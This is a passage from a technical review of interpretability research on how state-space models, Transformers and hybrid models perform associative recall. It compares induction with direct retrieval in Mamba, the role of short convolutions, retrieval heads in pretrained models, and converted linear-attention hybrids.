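The vectors that pass between layers are the most defensible basis for comparison, since all the architectures have them. The main recall results and the experiments of Kale and colleagues both use these vectors. Measurements of them support claims about where information is at a given depth. To claim which kind of component put it there, a researcher has to make a further choice about what to compare, and should state that choice.

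### Three proposed remedies

Some recent tests address parts of this problem. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same mechanism without first identifying that mechanism. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task, then check whether a model's internal vectors resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The two models get a congruity score of 0 if a model's own variants are always closer, and a score near 1 if there is no consistent difference.

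One test of the method used six hand-coded solutions to the problem of deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two count them. All the resulting models were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could barely separate them. The average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting solutions but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of naming the other person in a sentence, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of Transformers, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. Earlier circuit studies had found the same split.

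Of the three remedies, this is the closest to what a comparison of architectures needs, but Sun and Toneva tried it only on Transformers. It also requires knowing which components are irrelevant, and Méloux and colleagues showed that many different answers to that question can be equally good. Finally, it judges similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one model's vectors into the other's, so an SSM and a Transformer could follow the same steps and still fail the test because they store the results in different forms.

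Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with chance. The method treats a patching score as an average over a stated set of inputs and interventions, and puts error bounds around it. For scores between 0 and 1, the number of tests n needed for a margin of ε with error probability δ is at most

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The recall experiments used 320 evaluation texts, which gives a margin of about 7.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. That is precise enough for the four successful recall models at width 256, where the best restoration beat the others by more than 80 points. A margin of one point would require about 18,400 texts. The formula assumes that the researcher fixes the sample size in advance, but Asiaee also provides bounds that remain valid if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts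 to the variation in the data reduced the required sample size by a factor of 10 to 30.

Stating the set of interventions also reveals a choice that papers often leave implicit and that can affect the result. A model may pass when researchers swap a tenth of its variables and fail when they swap half. But the bounds don't show whether the metric was a good one. Asiaee's recovery score, for example, turns negative values into zero, which hides components that suppress the right answer. Bounds computed from many texts but only one trained model also don't show what another training run would produce. For a claim about an architecture, the relevant sample size is the number of trained models, which is small in most studies.

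The remaining proposal directly addresses rival explanations. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, start with a set of candidate mechanisms that all fit the observed data. Their procedure finds an intervention on which the candidates disagree, runs it on the real system and discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong, repeating until no permitted intervention up to a set cost can separate those that remain. If the true mechanism was among the original candidates, the survivors agree with the real system on every such intervention, though they may still differ in their details.

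The researchers tested the procedure on images of three handwritten digits in which ink colour correlated with digit size. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from labels based on its shape 26% of the time, the same rate at which labels based on colour differed from those based on shape. The procedure needed 13.6 interventions per image on average to certify which mechanism a network was using.

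The proviso about the candidates is the weak point. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the procedure could issue worthless certificates with no sign that anything was wrong. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these certificates. In the recall experiments, each candidate placed the key's identity at the key, the value or the query at the start of the second layer. A model that keeps it at some other token fits none of the candidates.

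## How a finer measurement changed the conclusion about Mamba

Aryaman Arora and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 21 May 2025. In version 2, posted in June, they titled a section "(Most) SSMs do not learn induction to solve AR". In version 3, dated 30 January 2026, they concluded that Mamba does learn induction.

Version 2 classed Mamba as using direct retrieval because, in the best models, only the vector at the query restored the answer. But the researchers had not looked inside the sequence mixer, and they listed this as a limitation.

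### What the layer boundary hides

A Mamba layer can move information between tokens in two places, first in its short convolution and then in its SSM.

In the earlier example, A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the convolution could carry C forward to a later token, where the SSM would store the 3 under C. The pair would then be in the SSM's state, which is not passed to other layers. The layer's output at that token depends on what the SSM reads from the state there, and it need not contain the pair. At the final C, the SSM would look up C and output 3.

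Now suppose the convolution contributes nothing, and the SSM somehow links C with 3 by itself. Measurements at the boundary would come out the same:

| Vector put back | If the convolution forms the pair | If the SSM does everything |
|---|---|---|
| Key, value or any other earlier token, between the layers | No effect | No effect |
| Query, between the layers | Full recovery | Full recovery |
| Convolution's output at the key, inside the first layer | No effect | Full recovery |
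| Convolution's output where the pair forms, inside the first layer | Full recovery | No such token |

The restored likelihood of 90.3% at the query shows that the answer had reached the query by the end of the first layer. It can't show how the answer got there, because every route through the layer would give the same number.

A single Mamba layer could carry out both steps of induction, one in the convolution and one in the SSM. Mamba's success with only one layer is therefore not the independent support for direct retrieval that it had seemed to be.

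### Removing the convolution

Version 2 already contained a strong hint. The researchers retrained Mamba with convolutions spanning four, three, two and one tokens, and with no convolution. Accuracy jumped when the span went from one to two, and Mamba failed to learn the task without a convolution. A convolution that spans one token can only rescale that token. Pairing a value with its key requires the previous token, which a convolution includes only if it spans at least two.

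Wider convolutions also made the models retrieve earlier, in the first layer. When the researchers replaced the short convolution in Based with a long one, its accuracy fell sharply too. They concluded that short convolutions are responsible for associating keys with values in both architectures. But a short convolution is not sufficient, since Hyena has one spanning three tokens and its accuracy at width 256 was only 29.69%.

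So version 2 had identified the component that mattered but still classified Mamba as using direct retrieval. An ablation can show that a model depends on a component without showing what information the component carries or which token receives it.

Okpekpe and Orvieto dispute how much the convolution matters. They report that Mamba, with a well-tuned learning rate, still performs well on recall after they remove its convolution or its gate.

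Boesch and Wee tested this objection directly. They used one-layer models of width 32, all with a state of 1,024 numbers, and switched a four-token convolution on or off. The convolution adds about 500 parameters and nothing to the SSM's state, so the size of that state can't explain its effect. With 32 pairs in the text and the same learning rate throughout, they measured:

| Design | Without convolution | With convolution |
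|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1% | 59.2% |

Tuning the learning rate raised Gated DeltaNet without a convolution to 87.0%. The tuned version with a convolution scored 99.9%, so most of the original gap came from poor training. Mamba-2 without a convolution scored no higher than 17.2% at any of the three learning rates tested, while a model that picks a random value from the text would score about 6.8%. In this experiment, Okpekpe and Orvieto's objection therefore holds for Gated DeltaNet but not for Mamba-2.

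Depth may explain part of the remaining disagreement about Mamba. In a one-layer model without a convolution, nothing combines a value with its key before the value reaches the SSM. With two layers, the first SSM could carry the key to the value and the second could do the lookup. Mamba can learn this arrangement, at least on another task.

### Opening the layer

For version 3, Arora and colleagues applied interchange interventions to the parts inside the Mamba layer. In nine of the trained models, the convolution carried the key's identity to the next key. In one model it carried the identity to the value.

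In the example, the next key after C is F. A four-token convolution at F covers 2, C, 3 and F, so it can pass C and its value, 3, to the SSM together. The SSM stores the pair and retrieves the 3 when C reappears as the query. The researchers count this as induction because it has two stages, with the model first associating the key with its value and later looking up the association. In their revised account, Mamba performs induction with the help of its short convolution.

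Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how a single layer can do this. They removed Mamba's gate, nonlinear functions and forgetting, and they point out that this leaves linear attention with a convolution in front of it.

Their circuit needs a convolution of only two tokens. The layer makes two copies of each token's vector x, and the convolution delays one copy by a step. At position t, the SSM therefore receives both xₜ₋₁ and xₜ, and it stores xₜ under the name xₜ₋₁. When the model reads the state with a query q, the result is

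output = Σₜ xₜ ⟨xₜ₋₁, q⟩

The angle brackets stand for a dot product, which in the ideal case is 1 when the two tokens are the same and 0 when they differ. For the query C, the only term left is the one where the previous token was C and xₜ is 3. The sum also includes pairs such as C stored under 2, but these do no harm because the model never has to look up 2.

This ideal version needs vectors as long as the vocabulary. Realistic vectors are much shorter, so the dot products between different tokens' vectors are only close to zero, and the small errors add up as the text gets longer. Koren and colleagues compare the compressed state to a hash table, a data structure that stores entries under scrambled versions of their names.

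A model may not learn a circuit just because it could work, so Koren and colleagues also examined trained weights. Individual weights are hard to interpret because many sets of weights compute the same function, so they multiplied the weights into two matrices that stay the same across equivalent sets. In their trained linear model, one matrix compared the current query only with the token before each stored value, and the other passed on only the values. Both matrices had almost exactly the predicted structure, and the model failed completely when the researchers removed the convolution.

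In this circuit the pair forms at the value, while in most of the models from version 3 it forms one token later. This difference seems to matter little for solving the task. A two-token convolution can't carry C to F in one layer, but in the kernel experiments two tokens were enough for the jump in accuracy.

Convolution plays a similar role in theoretical work on a different task. *From Markov to Laplace* studies how Mamba learns from a prompt to predict Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the previous few. It finds that convolution is fundamental to Mamba's ability to represent the best statistical estimate. That makes sense because the estimate requires counting which token followed which, and a model has to bring neighbouring tokens together to count those pairs.

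### The off-by-one pattern

Two groups had found the same forward shift in pretrained Mamba models before the first version of the recall study appeared. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (July 2024) examined a 370-million-parameter model in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. The model had to complete sentences with the correct name. For example, if Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, the model should answer "Lucas".

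Several experiments pointed to layer 39 of 48 as a bottleneck. The researchers compared what each token added to that layer's state with the state at later tokens, and found that the lasting contributions came from the token after each name. Either an earlier layer had already moved information about each name to the next token, or the convolution in layer 39 was moving it.

The boundary measurement left the same ambiguity in the recall models, but here they resolved it by looking inside the layer. A convolution gives each token in its window a separate weight, so they could corrupt one token's contribution at a time. The important contribution at the token after the name would come from that token itself if an earlier layer had moved the name there, or from the token before it if the convolution was moving the name. The evidence favoured the convolution as the part that moved the name.

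They then edited the SSM input at the token after a name, subtracting the average input for that name and adding the average for a different one. This changed the model's preferred answer as intended more than 95% of the time, which is good evidence that the SSM takes the name from the shifted position.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, came closer to the recall task. They gave a pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters random text in which a token A is followed by B and later appears again, so that the model should predict B. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a replaced activation affect the output only along chosen routes. At each step they narrowed the search and measured how far the logit of B fell:

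| What they replaced | Where it mattered | Fall in the logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| The SSM's state just before the second A | Mainly layer 17 | 8.1 to 10.2 |
| The input to layer 17's SSM | The token after B | 9.1 to 16.8 |
| The input to layer 17's convolution, with B changed | B | 9.1 to 15.2 |
| The input to layer 17's convolution, with A changed | The first A | 8.3 to 11.4 |

The ranges cover distances of 8 to 128 tokens between the two As. Replacing the SSM's input at A or at B had almost no effect, even though the model has to connect those tokens. A and B both reach the state through the token after B, where the convolution merges them. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "off-by-one". In the recall task, the token after a value is the next key, so the small models in version 3 mostly do the same thing.

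Wang and colleagues had concluded in October 2024 that Mamba and Transformers implement the same induction algorithm. They also saw the one-token shift in a task about names, similar to the one Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used. Neither group could explain why Mamba delays the write by a token when it could store the information immediately.

The pattern could be found without a new benchmark, but only with a method that could distinguish the convolution's input from its output. The version 2 measurements could not do this.

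### Associative Treecall

In ordinary associative recall, every value comes right after its key, so a convolution can pair them by distance alone. Arora and colleagues designed a second task, Associative Treecall, to rule out this shortcut. They had in mind sentences like "John had chicken and Mary had pork", followed by a question about who ate the chicken. More words could come between "John" and "chicken" without changing the answer.

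A probabilistic context-free grammar generates the texts. It has terminals, which are the tokens that appear in the text, and nonterminals, which are placeholders. Rules replace each nonterminal with a string of symbols until only terminals are left. Where several rules apply, each has a fixed probability of being used.

In Treecall, every rule ends in a terminal, which becomes the parent of the other symbols produced by that rule. Here is a small grammar of this kind, with capitals for nonterminals:

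- S → X b Y k
- X → a m
- Y → c d p

Starting from S, these rules produce the text a m b c d p k. The first rule makes k the parent of b. It also makes k the parent of m and p, the final terminals of the strings that replaced X and Y. The full set of links is:

| Key (child) | Value (parent) | Distance in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| a | m | 1 |
| m | k | 5 |
| b | k | 4 |
| c | p | 2 |
| d | p | 1 |
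| p | k | 1 |

After the text and a divider, the model reads one terminal and has to give its parent. If the query is b, the answer is k, and a model that returned the next token would answer c. If a terminal appears more than once, the query refers to its last appearance.

The real grammars are much larger, with 40 nonterminals and up to five rules for each. The researchers varied the maximum length of a rule (5 or 10 symbols) and the number of terminals (20 or 8,192). Longer rules spread keys and values further apart, while more terminals give the model more possible associations to track.

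With 20 terminals and rules of up to 10 symbols, Mamba reached 92.19% at width 256, compared with 80.94% for Attention. This was surprising because the designers had expected variable distances to be hard for SSMs tuned for ordinary recall.

Measurements at the layer boundary gave mostly the same grouping as before. Attention and Based used induction, storing the key's identity at the value, while Mamba, Hyena and H3 appeared to use direct retrieval. BaseConv also used induction, although it had failed at ordinary recall. With 8,192 terminals, the models that appeared to retrieve directly did so mainly in the second layer.

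A model can score fairly high on Treecall without learning to retrieve, because it can memorise the common pairings. One-layer Attention, which fails at ordinary recall, still scored 74.69% with 20 terminals and the shorter rules, while two-layer Attention scored 96.25%.

In version 3, the researchers removed Mamba's convolutions and trained it on Treecall. It reached 93.4% at width 256 and now used two-layer induction, as Attention does. Without convolutions, the first layer's SSM had to carry the key's identity to the value, and the second layer did the lookup.

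This shows that an SSM can perform the first step of induction. The standard Mamba probably doesn't use its SSM for this because the convolution offers an easier solution. The result also undermines any interpretation of version 2 in which SSMs are inherently limited to direct retrieval.

The reason Mamba without convolutions learned Treecall but not ordinary recall is less clear. Models trained on Treecall went through their data 32 times instead of 16, which may have helped. Memorising pairings could also let the model improve early in training, whereas the pairs in ordinary recall are random, so the model can't improve until it learns to connect them. Okpekpe and Orvieto's results suggest that with better training it might learn ordinary recall too.

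### How much the wider definition gives up

Version 3 based its conclusion about Mamba partly on new evidence and partly on a broader definition of "induction". Version 2's description required a model to store the association at the value and use two layers. The two-stage definition drops both requirements. A critic could object that the claim became true only because the definition became easier to satisfy.

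This is partly right. A model with a fixed-size state can't reread the text when the query arrives, so almost any such model that solves recall will have already associated C with 3. The definition still excludes some solutions, such as storing every token with its position, then finding the position of C and fetching the token that came next. But it excludes fewer than before, so learning that a model "uses induction" now tells us less about how it works.

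A worse problem with the old definition was that its result depended on where the layer boundaries fell. Based and Mamba both pair keys with values in a short convolution and then look them up in a fixed-size state. Based does these steps in consecutive layers, using linear attention for the lookup, so a measurement at the boundary between the layers detected the pairs. Mamba does both steps in a single layer, using an SSM for the lookup, so a measurement at the end of that layer came too late to detect them. The contrast between "induction" in Based and "direct retrieval" in Mamba came largely from this difference in layer design.

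The smaller capacity of direct retrieval was already a weak explanation for Mamba's lower score at 32 pairs, and that explanation no longer applies if Mamba also performs induction.

Some differences remain under the wider definition. The attention model forms the pairs in its first attention layer and keeps a separate entry for every token, while Mamba forms them with a convolution and compresses them into its state. An engineer who took "direct retrieval" to mean that Mamba's SSM performs recall alone might have removed the convolution to save computation, and lost the model's recall. It is more useful here to name the component and the token at which it acts than to choose between two labels.

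Version 3 did not make the same measurements inside DeltaNet or Hyena, so their classification as direct retrieval still rests on measurements at the edges of components. Hyena's short convolution could be forming pairs that its later parts fail to retrieve reliably. DeltaNet is harder to guess at because the related Gated DeltaNet reached 87.0% in Boesch and Wee's experiment with one layer and no convolution, so its state update may do much of the pairing itself.

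## Whether findings from small models hold in pretrained ones

The recall study measured models of one to three layers, trained only on synthetic text. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied pretrained models, which learn from large amounts of ordinary text. Most had seven or eight billion parameters. They concluded that Transformers and SSMs find information in a prompt using the same two-step procedure, which they call gather-and-aggregate. This contradicted Aryaman Arora and colleagues, who at that point still held that most SSMs retrieve directly. Bick and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the small models and synthetic tasks, and warned that such setups may reveal mechanisms that don't carry over to real language models.

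### Gather and aggregate heads

The main example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. One question asks for the central node of Wi-Fi operations and gives four options on separate lines: A. WPA, B. Access Point, C. WAP and D. Access Port. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model has to give a letter.

A gather head copies information from each option's tokens, such as "B. Access Point", into the line break that ends the option, so one vector holds both the letter and the text. An aggregate head in a later layer puts most of its attention weight on the second of the four line breaks and brings the letter B to the end of the prompt, where the model answers.

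This resembles induction because the model first joins two pieces of information and later looks them up. But the query doesn't repeat an earlier key, so something has to mark option B as correct before the aggregate head can pick it out.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found signs of such marks in two Transformers. Using simple classifiers trained on the vectors at the line breaks, they could usually identify the right option. When they shuffled the letters, they could still read the position of the right answer from the vector after the last option, but not its letter, which became readable only near the end of the prompt. Patching the part of that earlier vector that the classifier relied on had almost no effect on the answer, so the model may not use the information in that form.

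A state-space model such as Mamba has no attention weights, but unrolling its recurrence gives a weight between every pair of positions. Bick and colleagues could therefore draw and edit a map for Mamba like a Transformer's attention map. Mamba's maps were smoother, with weight spread onto neighbouring tokens.

### One head in a pruned model

To find these heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer with 32 layers. Its average score on six tests of knowledge and common sense fell steadily, but its MMLU score barely changed until they removed layer 17 (counting from 0), when it dropped sharply. They then kept layers 0 to 17 and switched off heads in layers 16 and 17 one at a time to see which mattered. Finally, they switched off all but one gather head in layer 16 and one aggregate head in layer 17.

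They did the same with two SSMs, Llamba-8B (built on Mamba-2) and Falcon-Mamba-7B (built on the original Mamba), keeping a few more heads or channels in each. These are the MMLU scores of the pruned models, where guessing gives 25%:

| Pruned model | Both kinds kept | Aggregate only | Gather only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Llamba-8B | 58.9% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
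| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 52.3% | 35.9% | 39.4% | 25.0% |

Switching off a single head in the pruned Llama lowered its MMLU score from 66% to chance, while its average on the knowledge tests stayed at about 39%.

The full model depends less on these two heads than that result suggests. The result came from a model with 14 of its 32 layers removed and 62 other heads in the last two layers switched off, so nothing was left to take over. On recall from a dictionary of 20 pairs, the full model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. On MMLU, the full model still scored 61.9% after losing its ten most important retrieval heads, and fell to 38.1% after losing 20.

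The steady knowledge score is also a weak control in the pruned model. Two of the six tests offer two options and the others mostly offer four, so guessing would average about 33%. The pruned model scores 39%, so it could drop only about six points before reaching chance. The full model gives better evidence, because its knowledge average fell only from 68.5% to 64.8% when it lost 20 heads.

The prompt also affects how concentrated retrieval looks. Bick and colleagues ended the dictionary prompt with either "is" or "is" followed by a space. Without the space, removing single heads had clear effects at 20 to 30 pairs. With the space, which is more natural, similar effects appeared only with much longer dictionaries. Bick and colleagues suggest that the model then spreads retrieval over more heads.

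The published list of the 50 most important heads for recall in Llama-3.1-8B includes neither of the two heads above, although removing the aggregate head did enough damage that it should rank near the top. The list may belong to a different model, because every head number in it is below 24 and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer.

### Whether SSMs share the procedure

Bick and colleagues' best evidence that these heads gather and aggregate comes from restricting what the heads could read. They let the gather heads mix tokens only within a single answer option, and the aggregate heads read only the final token of each option. The pruned models, including both SSMs, kept their MMLU accuracy under these limits.

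The claim that SSMs arrive at this procedure by themselves has less support. Llamba-8B was distilled from Llama-3.1-8B, meaning it was trained to imitate that model, and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same two layers as its teacher's. Only Falcon-Mamba developed them independently. Bick and colleagues write that removing one or two critical heads brings every architecture close to chance, but in both SSMs, removing either kind of head alone left the score well above the 25% expected by chance.

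They also tested whether SSM layers could replace attention layers. They trained each layer of a Llamba model separately to imitate the matching Llama layer, without training the whole model together. The resulting model scored 64% on the knowledge tests, against 69% for Llama, but only 33% on MMLU, against 67%. They then put back one original Llama layer at a time. Most of these swaps barely changed the MMLU score or lowered it, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring only the aggregate head in that layer gave 44%, and adding a second such head gave 50%.

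So two attention heads were responsible for the whole gain. But the finished Llamba-8B, whose layers were trained jointly, scores 60.7% on MMLU without any attention. Much of the shortfall in the 33% score must have come from layers that hadn't been trained together, and less from the limits of SSM layers.

Bick and colleagues switched off nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B, a hybrid, but only at the last token, so the heads could still gather information at earlier tokens. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge average stayed at about 70%. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, found a similar contrast in Jamba, another hybrid. Removing all its attention lowered its MMLU score by about 42 points but its score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, by fewer than 7. Both models were trained with attention, so the results show what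 those models rely on, and an SSM trained without attention might manage differently.

### Mathematics, reasoning and chat

Bick and colleagues then ranked the heads of each full model by how much recall dropped without them, and switched off the highest-ranked ones. BBH stands for BIG-Bench Hard.

| Model and heads switched off | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20 heads | 68.1 → 38.1 | 27.3 → 9.4 | 45.1 → 29.2 | 68.5 → 64.8 |
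| Zamba2-7B, 60 heads | 65.1 → 36.2 | 60.5 → 7.2 | 33.0 → 15.9 | 70.6 → 66.5 |
| Llamba-8B, 30 heads | 60.7 → 58.1 | not tested | 11.0 → 11.4 | 69.1 → 68.2 |

In the Transformer and the hybrid, school mathematics and multi-step reasoning depend heavily on heads that a dictionary task can identify. This makes sense, because solving a word problem requires going back to the numbers in the question.

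The table doesn't establish Bick and colleagues' stronger claim that weak retrieval explains why SSMs trail on these tests. They left Llamba out of GSM8K because it had no training on mathematical data, and its BBH score is about 11% with or without the heads. Other gaps in its training could explain that low score.

They attribute Llamba-8B's small losses to redundancy, with many heads each contributing a little. Alternatively, the heads selected using the dictionary task may be the wrong ones for MMLU in this model. The smaller Llamba-3B declined more sharply, from 52.5% to 42.6% on MMLU after losing ten heads.

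The format of a test can change how much it depends on these heads. In the regular version of ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the model scores the text of each answer. With 20 heads turned off, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 54.9% to 47.3% on this version and from 84.3% to 49.3% on a chat version of the same questions. Bick and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the conversation format, which spreads the relevant content over several turns and so gives the model more to retrieve. But the chat version also requires the model to write a reply that exactly matches the expected answer, and turning off the heads may have disrupted that too.

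### What an MMLU score measures

Bick and colleagues conclude that MMLU, which people usually treat as a test of knowledge, mainly reflects retrieval from the prompt in the models they tested. They base this on the pruned Llama, which scored 66% on MMLU but did badly on other knowledge tests.

This can't be quite right, because the prompt doesn't say which option is correct. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and gives the right letter for a share r of those it knows. If it guesses on everything else, then

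score = 25% + 75% × k × r

A score of 66.3% requires k × r to be about 0.55, so the pruned Llama must have retained the knowledge to answer at least 55% of the questions. Its scores on the other tests may be low because those tests compare the probabilities of whole answers, and removing the last 14 layers could damage a model's ability to predict text more than its ability to choose among four letters.

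A high MMLU score is therefore still evidence of knowledge, but a low one is ambiguous. If models guess at random among the four options on the remaining questions, a model that knows 80% of the answers but gives the right letter for only half of those scores 55%, the same as a model that knows 40% and always gives the right letter for them. A designer who saw only the scores might add training data to a model that needed better retrieval.

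A later experiment suggests that choosing a letter and recalling from a dictionary are less alike than the first paper implied. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, distilled the Transformer Llama-3.2-1B into models that kept some or none of its attention heads:

| Model | Dictionary recall | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer | 99.3% | 46.0% |
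| No attention heads kept | 13.2% | 39.2% |
| Ten attention heads kept | 99.0% | 42.1% |

Without attention, the model lost nearly all its recall but only about a third of its MMLU margin over guessing. Ten heads restored almost all the recall but less than half of the lost MMLU points. A model based on Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the same pattern. An SSM trained without attention can apparently learn to match four letters to four options even when it can't handle a long dictionary.

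MMLU also mixes different kinds of knowledge. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used a method from exam design to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. It found that the science and technology questions and the remaining questions measure abilities that aren't interchangeable, and that overall rankings followed the remaining questions more closely. The paper describes MMLU as weighted towards retrieval, but it uses "retrieval" to mean recalling facts learned in training, so this description doesn't support Bick and colleagues' claim.

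*Models Know Models Best* (2026) runs MMLU in two formats, one in which the model picks a letter and one without letters, in which it scores the text of each option separately. If an SSM trailed a Transformer only in the letter format, that would be good evidence that it had the knowledge but couldn't give the answer as a letter.

### How far the two sides still disagree

In January 2026, Aryaman Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba does perform induction, which they had previously missed. They used the same kind of small models and the same synthetic task as before, so the synthetic setting can't have been the main reason they missed it.

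Most of these small models also show the one-token shift that Wang and colleagues, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, saw in larger pretrained models. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tried names several tokens long, the lasting contribution to the state still came one token after the name's first token.

Bick and colleagues used a synthetic task to find their retrieval heads, and they write that such setups are useful for learning what an architecture can express. But a model trained only on a synthetic task needs to learn just enough to pass it, whereas a pretrained model applies whatever procedures it learned from ordinary text.

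The accounts still differ on where the first step happens. In the small Mamba models, the convolution and the SSM complete both steps within one layer. In Falcon-Mamba, Bick and colleagues found the two steps in layers 35 and 36 of 64, and attributed both to those layers' SSM channels.

The length of the options may explain this. "A. WPA" can be split into five tokens: A, the full stop, W, PA and the line break. A convolution spanning four tokens would then reach back from the line break only to the full stop and miss the letter A, so an SSM layer would have to help gather the option.

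Small models can also split the two steps between SSM layers, as Mamba without convolutions did on Associative Treecall. Aryaman Arora and colleagues suggest that this may explain the induction-like mechanisms that Bick and colleagues found in pretrained SSMs. They add that the result highlights a difference between associative recall and real-world retrieval, and so concede part of the original warning. A researcher could test this explanation by restoring the convolution's output at each line break in Falcon-Mamba and measuring how much of the MMLU score returns.

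Agreement about Mamba also doesn't settle the question for other recurrent designs. Bick and colleagues call all of these designs "SSMs" and expect their findings to apply broadly, but the only pure SSMs they tested were versions of Mamba. Aryaman Arora and colleagues still class DeltaNet and Hyena as using direct retrieval.

Whether two models with the same two-step outline share a mechanism depends on how much detail "mechanism" covers. Wang and colleagues said that Mamba and Transformers do share one, despite the one-token shift. They also compared what the models represent, using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. For each feature in Pythia-160M, a Transformer, they found the Mamba feature that was active on the most similar set of tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia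 models trained from different random seeds.

By that measure, changing the architecture made only slightly more difference than changing the seed. But both models had trained on the same text, and the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token. Two models can also represent the same things but move them between tokens differently.

The shared outline helps predict which tasks will be hard. Any model that must join two pieces of information and find them again later should struggle when there are more pairs to keep apart. But the outline poorly predicts what will happen when an engineer changes the model. Switching off 20 retrieval heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by 30 points, while switching off 30 lowered Llamba-8B's by fewer than three.

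## Which component of a hybrid model earns its score

A hybrid model can move information between tokens through softmax attention or through its recurrent layers (linear attention or an SSM), and its score doesn't show which it used. Engineers need to know because hybrids need less compute on long texts thanks to the recurrent layers. If those layers contribute nothing to the answers, a simpler model would do as well. But they may contribute something that most benchmarks don't test, in which case an engineer who removes them may not notice the loss.

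Researchers investigate which component is responsible for a hybrid model's score by removing a component to see what the model can no longer do, or by copying a component's output from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. The two methods can give opposite impressions of the same component.

### Converted Transformers

Training a hybrid from scratch is expensive, so some researchers convert a trained Transformer instead. In LoLCATs, softmax attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens, and new linear attention covers everything earlier. A short round of further training then recovers most of the performance lost in the conversion.

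Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, rebuilt this method with a window of 64 tokens and gave the two parts fixed, equal weights. They then switched parts off and averaged the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. These are the results for Mistral-7B, a Transformer with seven billion parameters:

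| Parts switched on | Average score | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer | 68.3 | 100% |
| Sliding window and linear attention | 65.5 | 95.9% |
| Sliding window alone | 65.6 | 96.0% |
| Linear attention alone | 34.8 | 51.0% |
| No attention | 34.4 | 50.4% |

Linear attention alone recovers about half of the original score, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. Guessing would average about 33 on these tests, or 49% of the original score. So linear attention does almost nothing alone, and it adds nothing to the window. The checkpoint that the LoLCATs researchers released for Llama-3.1-8B similarly recovers 97% with both parts and 98% with the window alone. Llama-3-8B is a partial exception, since adding linear attention to the window raises the recovered share from 92.3% to 94.7%.

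Benfeghoul and colleagues traced the problem to the training objective. LoLCATs trains the combined output of the window and linear attention to match the output of the original attention. When they trained linear attention to match that output separately, linear attention alone recovered 69.2% of Mistral's performance, against 51.9% with the combined objective. Linear attention can therefore learn to be useful, and these tests can detect when it has. Under the combined objective, the window probably brings the output so close to the target that little error remains for linear attention to correct.

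A better baseline would have revealed the problem without the need to switch off any components. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) limited each token in ordinary Transformers to attending to 64 others, always including the first four in the text. Transformers put a lot of spare attention weight on those opening tokens, called attention sinks, and work badly without them. With no further training, these models recovered 99.0% of the original average score on a similar set of tests, while LoLCATs recovered 97.5%.

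The benchmarks evidently require little information from beyond the window, but GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, requires more. Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.8% on GSM8K with full attention, 2.7% with the 64-token window and 0.6% after conversion by LoLCATs. The linear attention didn't supply the information from beyond the window.

### Three ways to make the linear part matter

Benfeghoul and colleagues propose three fixes:

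- An inference-time hybrid trains linear attention alone to imitate the original attention weights, then adds the sliding window without further training.
- HedgeCATs starts the same way but then briefly fine-tunes the model with both parts on.
- Scheduled Sliding-window Dropout switches the window off at random during fine-tuning, for example 90% of the time in the first pass through the data, then 75%, then 50%.

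For Mistral-7B, the shares of original performance are:

| Method | Both parts | Window alone |
|---|---|---|
| LoLCATs-style conversion | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| Inference-time hybrid | 96.7% | 90.3% |
| HedgeCATs, one pass | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| Scheduled dropout, five passes | 97.1% | 93.8% |

Benfeghoul and colleagues reasonably take the gap between the columns as a sign that the model now uses its linear attention, but the gap opened mainly because the score with the window alone fell. The score with both parts rose by little more than a point at best.

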